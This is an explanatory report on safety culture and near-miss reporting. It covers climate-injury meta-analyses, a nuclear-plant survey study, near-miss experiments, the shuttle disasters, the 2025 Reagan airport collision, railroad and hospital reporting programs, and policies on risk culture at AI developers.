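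Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Group climate therefore accounts for about 15 percent of the differences in injuries between groups, and other causes and luck account for the rest. For individuals, climate accounts for 2 percent. These figures are corrected for the unreliability of the measures, so they overstate how well a manager could predict injuries from a real survey. Without the correction, the group correlation is −0.34, which amounts to about 12 percent.

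Many of the pooled studies compared climate with injuries that had already happened, but injuries can change attitudes. If a machine crushes a worker's hand, colleagues may give their managers lower marks in the next survey, even if the climate had nothing to do with the accident. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) therefore separated studies by whether the climate survey or the injuries came first.

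| What came first | What it predicted | Results pooled | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group climate | Later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| Injuries | Later group climate | 10 | −0.29 |
| Injuries | Later individual climate | 32 | −0.16 |

Past injuries predicted group safety climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, but Beus and colleagues called the difference very small, and it is well within the margin of error. A 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found that climate correlated more strongly with later injuries than with past ones, but it mixed group and individual studies. Nobody has shown convincingly that either prediction is better.

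A correlation of −0.24 means that climate accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in later injuries. To see how little that helps, take 100 work groups and split them in half by climate score. About 29 of the 50 groups with the worse scores would end up in the half with more injuries, compared with 25 if the scores were useless. (This assumes that both measures roughly follow bell curves.)

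The correlation also varied between settings, and Beus and colleagues estimated that it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18 in a given setting. The correlation was weaker in studies that counted injuries over longer periods, so an old survey is probably a poor guide to current risk. The best single predictor was how committed employees thought their managers were to safety, with a correlation of −0.30.

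Newer reviews tend to address different questions. A 2019 review by He and colleagues studied what shapes safety climate and relied on earlier meta-analyses, including these two, for the link between climate and injuries. Syed-Yahya, Idris and Noblet (2022), in *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance*, reviewed research on how safely people behave, which is easier to study than accidents but less directly related to what an operator wants to know.

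### The nuclear-plant study

Morrow and colleagues tested whether culture scores predict how well a whole plant runs. In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to answer the survey. Just under half replied, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 of the country's 65 nuclear sites. They then compared each site's score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows eight of these measures, with "n.s." for correlations that were not statistically significant.

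| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Complaints to the NRC by people at the site | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings tagged with an underlying weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) |
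| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.31 |
| Worker injuries | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) |

Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned shutdowns. The score accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in shutdowns in 2010 and 7 percent in 2011. With only 63 sites, the true correlation for 2011 could be from about −0.02 to −0.49.

The overall score's average correlation across all 11 measures was nearly the same in both years, at −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011, although Morrow and colleagues thought that the same-year correlations tended to be stronger. But the pattern of correlations changed a lot from one year to the next, and only three of the 11 measures had a significant correlation in both years.

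Chance is unlikely to explain all of these results, since 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant and chance alone would produce about one. But some of the measures overlap, and several are judgements about culture. If employees rate a plant's safety culture poorly and inspectors also label its lapses as signs of a weak culture, the two measures of culture agree, but this doesn't show that either predicts accidents.

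The study also did not test whether the survey improved on predictions made from a plant's past record alone. A plant with many shutdowns in 2010 may well have had an above-average number in 2011 too. If so, a survey that only reflected the problems of 2010 would still appear to predict those of 2011.

Earlier studies that followed organisations over time had mixed results, according to Morrow and colleagues. In one, safety climate predicted minor injuries at a manufacturer over five months. In another, it predicted safer behaviour but not the next year's accidents. A third, of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, was too small to find a significant link.

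### Reasons to distrust the scores

In many studies, the same people supply both the survey answers and the injury data. A worker who likes the company might rate its safety highly and also forget a minor injury, which would create a correlation even if the two were unrelated. In the individual-level studies that Christian and colleagues pooled, 92 percent of the safety measures were self-reported. If this bias produced the link with injuries, the link should be weaker in official records, but it was stronger. For groups, the correlation was −0.42 with medical and government records and −0.21 with self-reports.

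Official records are biased too. Beus and colleagues cite a federal audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers hide more injuries where the safety climate is bad, the records will understate the link between climate and injuries, much as fear made some of Edmondson's hospital units look safer.

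Some surveys also measure the wrong thing by including questions about how dangerous the job is. Roofers will give worse answers than accountants and have more injuries, however good their managers are. Beus and colleagues found that such questions inflated the link between past injuries and climate. The surveys in their studies of later injuries contained very few off-topic questions, which is one reason to prefer the −0.24 figure.

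Staff may give the answers they think their employer expects. In the nuclear survey, statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7, but the answers had little or no link with most of the performance measures. Statements about managers' commitment to safety averaged 5.07 and were much more closely linked to performance. A survey should therefore ask people about their managers and colleagues more than about themselves.

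Even a genuine correlation doesn't show that improving the culture would prevent accidents. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), who advise organisations on safety culture, wrote that safety performance improves as safety culture does, and cited the two meta-analyses and the nuclear study. But the nuclear study compared different plants at one time, not the same plants as their cultures improved. An ageing plant with a tight budget could have unhappy staff and unreliable equipment, and a campaign to raise its survey score would not fix the equipment. Morrow and colleagues themselves said their data could not establish cause and effect.

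The biggest gap in this evidence is between injuries and catastrophes. The meta-analyses cover workplace injuries, but BP's injury rates had improved greatly before the Texas City explosion. The nuclear study is more relevant to major accidents because its safety-culture score was linked to how the reactors ran but not significantly to worker injuries. Still, an unplanned shutdown is much less serious than core damage and often means that a barrier has worked. No American plant suffered core damage in either year, so the study could not test whether culture predicts it. According to an older review for the NRC, evidence that culture affects safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

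### What surveys are still good for

Defenders of surveys can argue that a survey is useful even if it doesn't forecast accidents, because it can find a unit where people are afraid to speak up, and managers can then act on that directly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) cites surveys in which many NRC employees said they feared reprisal. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear oversight, but a regulator whose staff are afraid to object has a problem even if no accident follows.

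Surveys also help managers interpret the number of reports. Suppose one hospital unit files 40 incident reports and a similar unit files 10. If 90 percent of staff in the first unit and 40 percent in the second say they can safely report a mistake, underreporting is a likely reason for the second unit's low count. Its managers should audit some patient records before concluding that the unit is safer.

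The nuclear study offers some support for this use. Sites had more complaints to the NRC in both years when employees saw less of a "questioning attitude", meaning that people promptly identify and report problems (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they have lost confidence in their plant's own process. A rise in complaints to an outside agency may therefore be a bad sign, even though a rise in internal reports may be good.

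This defence works only if surveys can distinguish weak units from strong ones, and they don't always do so. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a scale built to measure safety culture failed to distinguish between groups at one plant that should have differed. There is also no agreed score below which a culture counts as unhealthy. At best, a manager can compare units or years and check the result against other evidence. EFCOG (2023), a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, describes a contractor that compared its 2017 and 2020 surveys with its performance data. This is sensible, but with only two surveys, almost any measure that changed steadily between them will seem to match.

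### Safety culture at AI developers

The evidence on AI developers is mostly about what they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety policies and gave xAI 50 percent for risk culture and 75 percent for "speak-up culture". The speak-up score rested on xAI's promises to let employees report concerns anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. The risk culture score included credit for xAI's plan to survey its employees. That survey is about future AI progress, such as gains in capability, so it would not show whether employees are afraid to report problems.

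The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers of the most advanced models to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples, as listed by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and internal reporting channels that get a proper response. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that developers should regularly tell employees about their whistleblower policy and let them challenge decisions. The experts who led the drafting thought existing legal protections were too limited and urged the EU's AI Office to open a dedicated channel where AI whistleblowers could communicate anonymously.

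Outside auditors could check whether a company keeps such promises. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which independent experts interview staff, read internal records and periodically assess safety culture in depth. They define four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out serious deception only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so for now a company could probably mislead its auditors about its culture.

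None of these scores, rules or proposals includes a measured link between culture and outcomes at an AI developer. A high mark for speak-up culture is evidence that a company has written a good policy, but not that its employees speak up or its systems cause fewer incidents.

Such a link would be hard to find even with good surveys. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. With ten companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant, but the nuclear study's correlation with the next year's shutdowns had a magnitude of only 0.27. Researchers could get more data by comparing teams within a company, as Edmondson did with hospital units, but the company would have to record incidents by team and share the results with outsiders.

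## Why do organisations fail to act on warnings they have?

When employees do speak up, managers still have to decide what the warning means. A near miss is easy to misread because it gives conflicting evidence about safety. Some barriers failed, but either the last one held or luck prevented an accident.

Suppose a manager thinks a system is equally likely to be sound or weak. In a sound system, a dangerous event reaches the last barrier once in 1,000 operations, and the barrier fails one time in ten. In a weak system, a dangerous event reaches it once in 100 operations, and the barrier fails half the time. Learning that an event reached the last barrier should raise the manager's estimate that the system is weak from 50 to 91 percent. Learning that the barrier then held should lower it to 85 percent. The near miss as a whole is therefore evidence that the system is weak, but a manager who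 notices only that the barrier held will lower the estimate from 50 to 36 percent.

In practice nobody knows these numbers, so the same record can support either reading. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of surveillance data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 such cases and Memphis had five, but the rate was about 8 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft at Atlanta and about 30 per 100,000 at Memphis. Memphis's higher rate could mean that a collision is more likely there, or that people there are better at handling aircraft close together.

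### Experiments on lucky escapes

Most people seem to find a near miss reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In one the mission succeeded, in another the flaw ruined it, and in the third the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and significantly better in both cases than after the failure.

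In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a likely storm. Everyone knew that a severe storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others. These figures come from the researchers' 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article.

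Participants who knew about the earlier escapes still put the chance of failure at 40 percent, but they felt more comfortable with it. The escapes were real evidence that the risk might be lower, because a rover with a 40 percent chance of being wrecked in each storm would survive three in a row only 22 percent of the time. The drivers could have defended their choice on those grounds if they had lowered their estimate.

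The effect of a near miss depends on how people describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, ran experiments about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later hurricane experiment, in which an escape without visible damage made people more optimistic but did not change their general taste for risk.

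An alarming description of a near miss may not make people more careful than if they had heard of no near miss. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, this research shows that people who hear that only luck prevented an accident are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear nothing. If so, a manager who circulates a frightening account of a near miss may do little more than cancel the false reassurance.

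Expertise does not seem to protect people from the effect, since Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports it among professional risk experts as well as the public. But people may respond differently to real storms than to imaginary ones. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a field study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first threatened South Carolina but hit North Carolina, and the researchers found no sign that this false alarm affected how people responded to the second.

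### Which near misses airlines learn from

Airlines have far more at stake than people in an experiment, and they employ specialists to study near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested whether US airlines' safety improved after different kinds of event, using data from 1990 to 2007. The study compared each airline with its own record at other times, so lasting differences between airlines could not produce the result.

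Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses with obvious dangers, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning. According to Georgetown University, an airline learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category that people already knew had caused accidents. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists events in the study, including faulty cockpit displays, poor handling while slowing down after landing, congestion on taxiways and false alarms.

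The result does not prove that airlines missed useful lessons. A false alarm may contain no useful information about crashes, in which case an airline loses little by ignoring it. Accidents are also so rare that a small improvement would be hard to detect.

Airlines can't investigate everything either. Madsen told the newspaper that, according to other studies, crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about 680 to look into every day. It makes sense to start with the kinds of error that have killed people before, but the airline will then probably learn about a new kind of danger only after it has caused an accident.

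### Normalization of deviance

An organisation can also investigate a warning carefully and still persuade itself to dismiss it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had stiffened in the cold, and hot gas leaked through.

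According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the shuttle's O-rings. When engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981, they calculated that a ring could survive much worse, and they had a second ring as a backup. They judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons through the proper channels. More flights came back safely with damaged rings, which seemed to confirm the judgement. When the damage got worse, the engineers extended the range they considered normal.

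Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because no accident has followed it. Her most important claim was that NASA's managers followed the rules before the Challenger accident and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, and that each step looked reasonable given the one before. If she is right, stricter enforcement of the rules would not have prevented the accident.

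The night before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued that it was too cold to fly. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the discussion had compared temperatures only among flights with damage to the rings that sealed the booster joints, and those flights showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights might have made the engineers' warning more persuasive. When the commission added them, it found that all four launches with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

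Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, and the shuttle disintegrated, killing another crew of seven. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed any foam, but investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights for which they had pictures. Managers had come to regard foam damage as something to repair between flights, and they turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing in orbit.

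Engineers Ireland attributes the Columbia accident to normalization of deviance and to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. Dozens of safe returns after earlier foam strikes were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Those strikes had mostly damaged heat-resistant tiles, whereas in the fatal one a large piece of foam broke a hole in the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material.

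Pilots can drift in the same way. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 came in steeply and fast to a short runway at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. According to Georgetown University's article, this kind of approach, a "slam dunk" landing, had worked before.

Leaders may be able to resist the drift. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is only modest evidence that the leaders' messages made the difference, because other things may have changed at the same time.

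### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a charted path, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, found that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing airplane, even if it kept to the riverbank. The system relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

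The investigators found records of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport in almost every source they checked.

| Source | Period | Close encounters | Who had the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programs | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines and an industry data pool run by the FAA |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA and the data pool |
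| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA and the data pool |
| ASRS reports | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and the data pool |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 | FAA and the data pool |

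Some events probably appear in several rows, and many of the radar encounters were legal passes in which the pilots could see each other. Even so, pilots and controllers had reported more than one close call a month in the four years before the collision.

Controllers at the airport had also identified the place. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet there in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. Former members told investigators that they repeated the proposal later and never learned why their superiors did not adopt it. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not find records of the requests or the replies, so this part of the account depends on what people remembered after a disaster.

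A later warning is better documented. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The head of the FAA's charting office confirmed in testimony that her office had made the group's other changes but left out the hotspots because the term applied to ground movements.

### Why no one acted

The FAA's air traffic branch had most of the data but looked for the wrong thing. An automated tool flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision because they concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. They did not normally check pilots' voluntary reports, and nobody had set a standard for how close was too close. The FAA could have used radar to count close encounters and helicopters flying too high, but did so only after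 the collision.

Other organisations had only some of the evidence. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and the pooled data but had no access to the radar measures, and it found no heightened risk of hitting a helicopter. A helicopter could set off an airliner's collision warning without the helicopter's crew finding out. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been setting off these warnings.

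The Army knew the least. Its pilots had filed no reports about close encounters near the airport. Defence policy required the Army to monitor their flight data, but it did not do so because the program had no funding. Radar data later showed that about half of the 523 flights along the northern part of Route 4 in a 13-month period had exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

Years of success also made the danger harder to see. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that controllers expected visual separation to work "because it has repeatedly worked as expected", and so found it harder to notice when it was failing. Controllers had also grown used to "making it work" in heavy traffic. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although there were enough staff to split the job. Until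 2023, supervisors had to log when and why they combined the two positions, and the NTSB thought dropping this rule had probably made combining them routine.

The main problem was that managers did little with what controllers told them. Controllers filed 520 voluntary reports about the airport in less than 13 years and said they felt comfortable reporting, so a survey of the tower's willingness to report might have given a good score. The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

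### What hindsight adds

Anyone who looks back from a disaster will find warnings. A *Harvard Business Review* article quoted by Mistake Bank (2011) reports that multiple near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis it examined, but this doesn't show how many near misses were not followed by a disaster. Suppose ten of 1,000 factories have a disaster, and all ten had near misses beforehand, as did 890 of the others. A factory with near misses then has a 1.1 percent chance of disaster, barely above the 1 percent for factories in general.

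The Washington warnings were also hard to pick out among the others. Controllers had filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace, and about one in 1,900 concerned a close call with a helicopter. Airliners there received urgent collision alerts on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257 by that rate, so an analyst who used it to decide where to look first would have started with other airports.

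This only partly excuses the FAA. The collision-warning equipment suppresses those urgent alerts close to the ground to avoid distracting pilots during landing, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so the alert rate didn't measure the risk at the most dangerous spot. The controllers also didn't need hindsight, because they had picked out three places before the accident, including the one where the aircraft collided.

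### How investigators pick out weak signals

Airline safety investigators have to decide every day which events are warnings of serious danger. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) discusses *Close Calls* (2014), the social scientist Carl Macrae's study of investigators at five large airlines and two air safety agencies in Britain and Australia. Some dangers are obvious, as when a Boeing 747 missed a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in 1989. But a controller who almost confuses two call signs may never notice, and the event may leave no trace.

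In Macrae's account, good investigators treat a strange report as a sign that the airline may not understand its own operation, and calculating how likely an accident is is not their main aim. They look for details that conflict with what everyone believes, compare the event with past accidents, and connect minor reports that nobody had linked. They also ask how much protection was left when the event ended. A serious fault that several barriers could still have stopped may matter less than a milder one that only luck stopped.

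One of the Washington reports shows why this is useful. A pilot landing on runway 33 told the ASRS that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the airplane and then seemed to turn directly into its path. The report contradicts the assumption that a pilot who reports seeing an aircraft will avoid it. Filing it with thousands of others under "close call, no injuries" would obscure that. An investigator of the kind Macrae describes would ask how often helicopter pilots were looking at the wrong airplane. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight.

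Macrae's study is better evidence of how investigators think than of how well their methods work, because he watched them find signals but nobody could tell him which signals they had wrongly dismissed.

### Can organisations learn fast enough?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable, even with good investigators, in systems that have two properties. The first is complexity, which lets small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to stop and think.

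Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island reactor accident. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it, and operators took this to mean it had closed. In his view, the meaning of such a signal becomes clear only afterwards. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with examples of organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations constantly look for small failures, train for surprises, and let whoever knows most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, describes a seaman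 who admitted losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the seaman received a formal commendation the next day.

Thinkers50's *Management In The Age Of Meltdowns* takes a position between the two, arguing that nobody can predict every path to catastrophe in a complex system, but small failures often expose hidden interactions before a large one does.

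In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using near misses with American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He found a long series of close calls, which the organisations involved had often hidden or explained away, and concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth. He had expected the high-reliability view to do well because no weapon had ever detonated by accident. A defender of that view can answer that the barriers held every time. The near misses are again ambiguous, and accident records can't easily settle the question because both theories expect accidents to be rare.

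The theories fit different cases. Perrow's theory explains the 737 MAX and Davis-Besse fairly well, because the designers had not foreseen how the trouble would develop. It is much less convincing for Washington, where a helicopter route crossed just below a landing path. That danger was simple, and the controllers understood it well enough to circle it on a chart. The Berkeley researchers had admired the habit on aircraft carriers of letting the people who know most decide, and that habit was missing in Washington.

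## Do reporting programs make systems safer?

A reporting program makes a system safer if more accidents would have happened without it. Nobody can run the same hospital with and without a program in the same year, so most studies compare the years before and after it began. But organisations usually make other changes at the same time. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) cites a group of American hospitals whose death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 26 percent after the group introduced incident reporting. The group was also running other improvement projects, and the researchers who studied it conceded that they could not credit the fall to reporting alone.

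Organisations also tend to start programs after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a railroad has 100 equally safe yards that each average ten derailments a year. The ten worst yards in any year will average about 16 through bad luck alone. If the railroad starts a reporting program at those ten yards, their derailments will probably fall by more than a third the next year, even if the program does nothing.

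A reporting program can also change the numbers people use to judge it. At one American railroad, disciplinary hearings fell by 39 percent after one began. That saved money, but the program protected people from discipline when they reported their mistakes, so hearings could have fallen even if crews broke just as many rules.

### Four American railroads

The most informative test so far is *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019), which covers a program the Federal Railroad Administration tried at two freight and two passenger railroads. Employees sent reports to an outside body, which removed identifying details. A team of managers, union members and government inspectors then looked for causes and recommended fixes. The evaluation followed each site for about five years. Because the sites started at different times,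 a single change in national conditions was less likely to explain all the results.

| Site | Outcome | Change at the site | Change at the comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-factors derailments per 100,000 cars moved | −41% | +9%, not significant |
| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | −30% | No comparison |
| 2 | Injuries per month | −18% | No comparison |
| 3 | Yard derailments per month | −20%, not significant | No comparison |
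| 4 | Human-factors derailments per year | −41%, not significant | −39% |

Site 1 provides the best evidence that the program worked. The team there had added a camera to the yard and made switch positions easier to see. Derailments fell at Site 1 but not at a similar site on the same railroad. Regression to the mean can't explain much of the fall, because the "before" period lasted three and a half years and included roughly 200 derailments, a total that chance alone would typically change by only about 7 percent. However, Site 1 began with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate and still had the higher rate afterwards, so it may have had more problems that were easy to fix. Another safety program was also running at Site 1. Ranney and colleagues think the comparison accounts for this, but it does only if the other program also covered the comparison site.

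Derailments at Site 4 also fell by 41 percent, but they fell almost as much in the parts of the railroad without the program. A simple before-and-after study would have counted the site as a second success. The comparison does not prove that the program was useless, because the site had only about 16 of these derailments before the program's fixes began and 11 afterwards. With so few, the program could have halved or doubled the rate without a clear effect appearing in the data.

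Employees at Site 4 filed more than three times as many reports per person as those at any other site. Many seem to have reported mainly to avoid punishment, and gave too little detail for the team to find causes. Unlike at the other sites, union members did not help carry out the fixes. The number of reports was therefore a poor guide to whether the program was working.

Interviews at Site 2 suggested a plausible way that reporting could prevent derailments. When crews damaged a switch by driving through it while it was in the wrong position, they used to try to repair it themselves, sometimes badly, and the next train could derail. Once the program protected them, they told a manager, who sent someone qualified to fix it. Derailments caused by damaged switches were less common in months when crews reported at least one such switch. But most of the months without reports came before the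 program began, so this is largely another before-and-after comparison.

The evaluators also chose different outcomes for different sites, after learning what the reports and fixes were about. This makes a real effect easier to find, but it also makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a real effect. The government research centre that ran the pilots helped evaluate them.

In a less encouraging follow-up, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2024), Multer, Safar and colleagues found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time. They could not separate the program's effect from that of other safety measures. The latest evaluation, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), examined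 how one of the largest railroads had set up its pilot, not whether the pilot reduced accidents.

### Hospitals

Medicine has many more studies, but few measured whether patients were safer. Stavropoulou and colleagues found 35 studies that examined what hospitals or health authorities had done with reports. In 33, someone had corrected a procedure or a piece of equipment, but there was little evidence that fewer patients were harmed as a result. Twelve described training prompted by reports, and only one of these measured whether it helped patients.

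Even when a study finds an improvement, the evidence is often the number of reports. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its reports to find the times of day when violence and self-harm peaked, then changed its staffing and introduced group therapy. Reported incidents fell significantly over two years. This result is more believable than most, because assaults are hard to overlook and staff are often the victims. A similar fall in reported drug errors would be weaker evidence, since nurses might have stopped reporting them.

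Researchers have not even established how to get hospital staff to report more incidents. *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, a systematic review published by Cochrane, found only four studies of attempts to do this, all with flaws. Reporting rose significantly in two, but the reviewers drew no conclusions for practice.

It may now be too late for the simplest comparison, between hospitals with and without a reporting system. Hölzing, Meybohm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Implementation and Use of (Critical) Incident Reporting Systems*, report that 96.6 percent of German hospitals had an internal reporting system by 2019. The few without one probably differ from the rest in other ways.

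Preventable harm remains common. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals that found it in 7 percent of admissions. Decades of reporting have not solved the problem, but this doesn't show that reporting achieved nothing, because the rate might have been higher without it.

### Near misses in industry

In *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, Woodier (2023) studied how hospitals could copy the success of safer industries. He reviewed 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other industries, and interviewed safety specialists in hospitals, aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. The specialists believed that learning from near misses had made their work safer or would do so. To his surprise, Woodier found little evidence that it had, in healthcare or other industries. He then searched for studies from before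 2000 and found little evidence there either.

Many of the articles that claimed a benefit had measured a fall in near misses and assumed that harm had fallen too. That follows only if near misses and harmful events have the same causes (the common cause hypothesis), which is true for some kinds of event but not others. A few articles claimed to have reduced harm by preventing events that had never harmed anyone.

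Woodier cautions that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of effect. Staff leave many near misses unreported, companies define them differently, and nobody can count the accidents that a fix prevented. But if the benefits were both big and easy to measure, a literature this large ought to contain some convincing cases.

Reporting might also make systems safer without anyone fixing the problems reported. Cooling (2017), in *Near Miss and Interventions*, studied a large British construction company where accidents had fallen as managers encouraged workers to report near misses. He could not find enough evidence that fixing the reported problems had caused the fall. He had earlier seen part of another large organisation set its employees a loose target of one report a day. The number of reports rose sharply, and several measures of safety improved, although managers seemed to have fixed little.

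Looking for hazards may have made people more careful, or managers may have become more vigilant because they expected criticism. In that case the benefit would probably fade when the campaign ended. Workers may also have hidden minor injuries to please managers who wanted good figures. Cooling's survey gives some support to the first explanation because it linked a good reporting culture to greater awareness of hazards, but it relied on workers' own opinions.

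### The argument from aviation

Aviation is the usual example of reporting that works. According to Stavropoulou and colleagues, people credited reporting with making air travel much safer and assumed that hospitals could learn from it. The timing fits this view, because reports to NASA have grown more than twentyfold since the program's early days and flying has become safer, even by Barnett's luck-adjusted figures.

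But over the same decades airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators, and equipment that warns pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Any of these would have made flying safer even if reporting hadn't increased. Reports may have helped engineers improve some of this equipment, but the two trends don't show how much.

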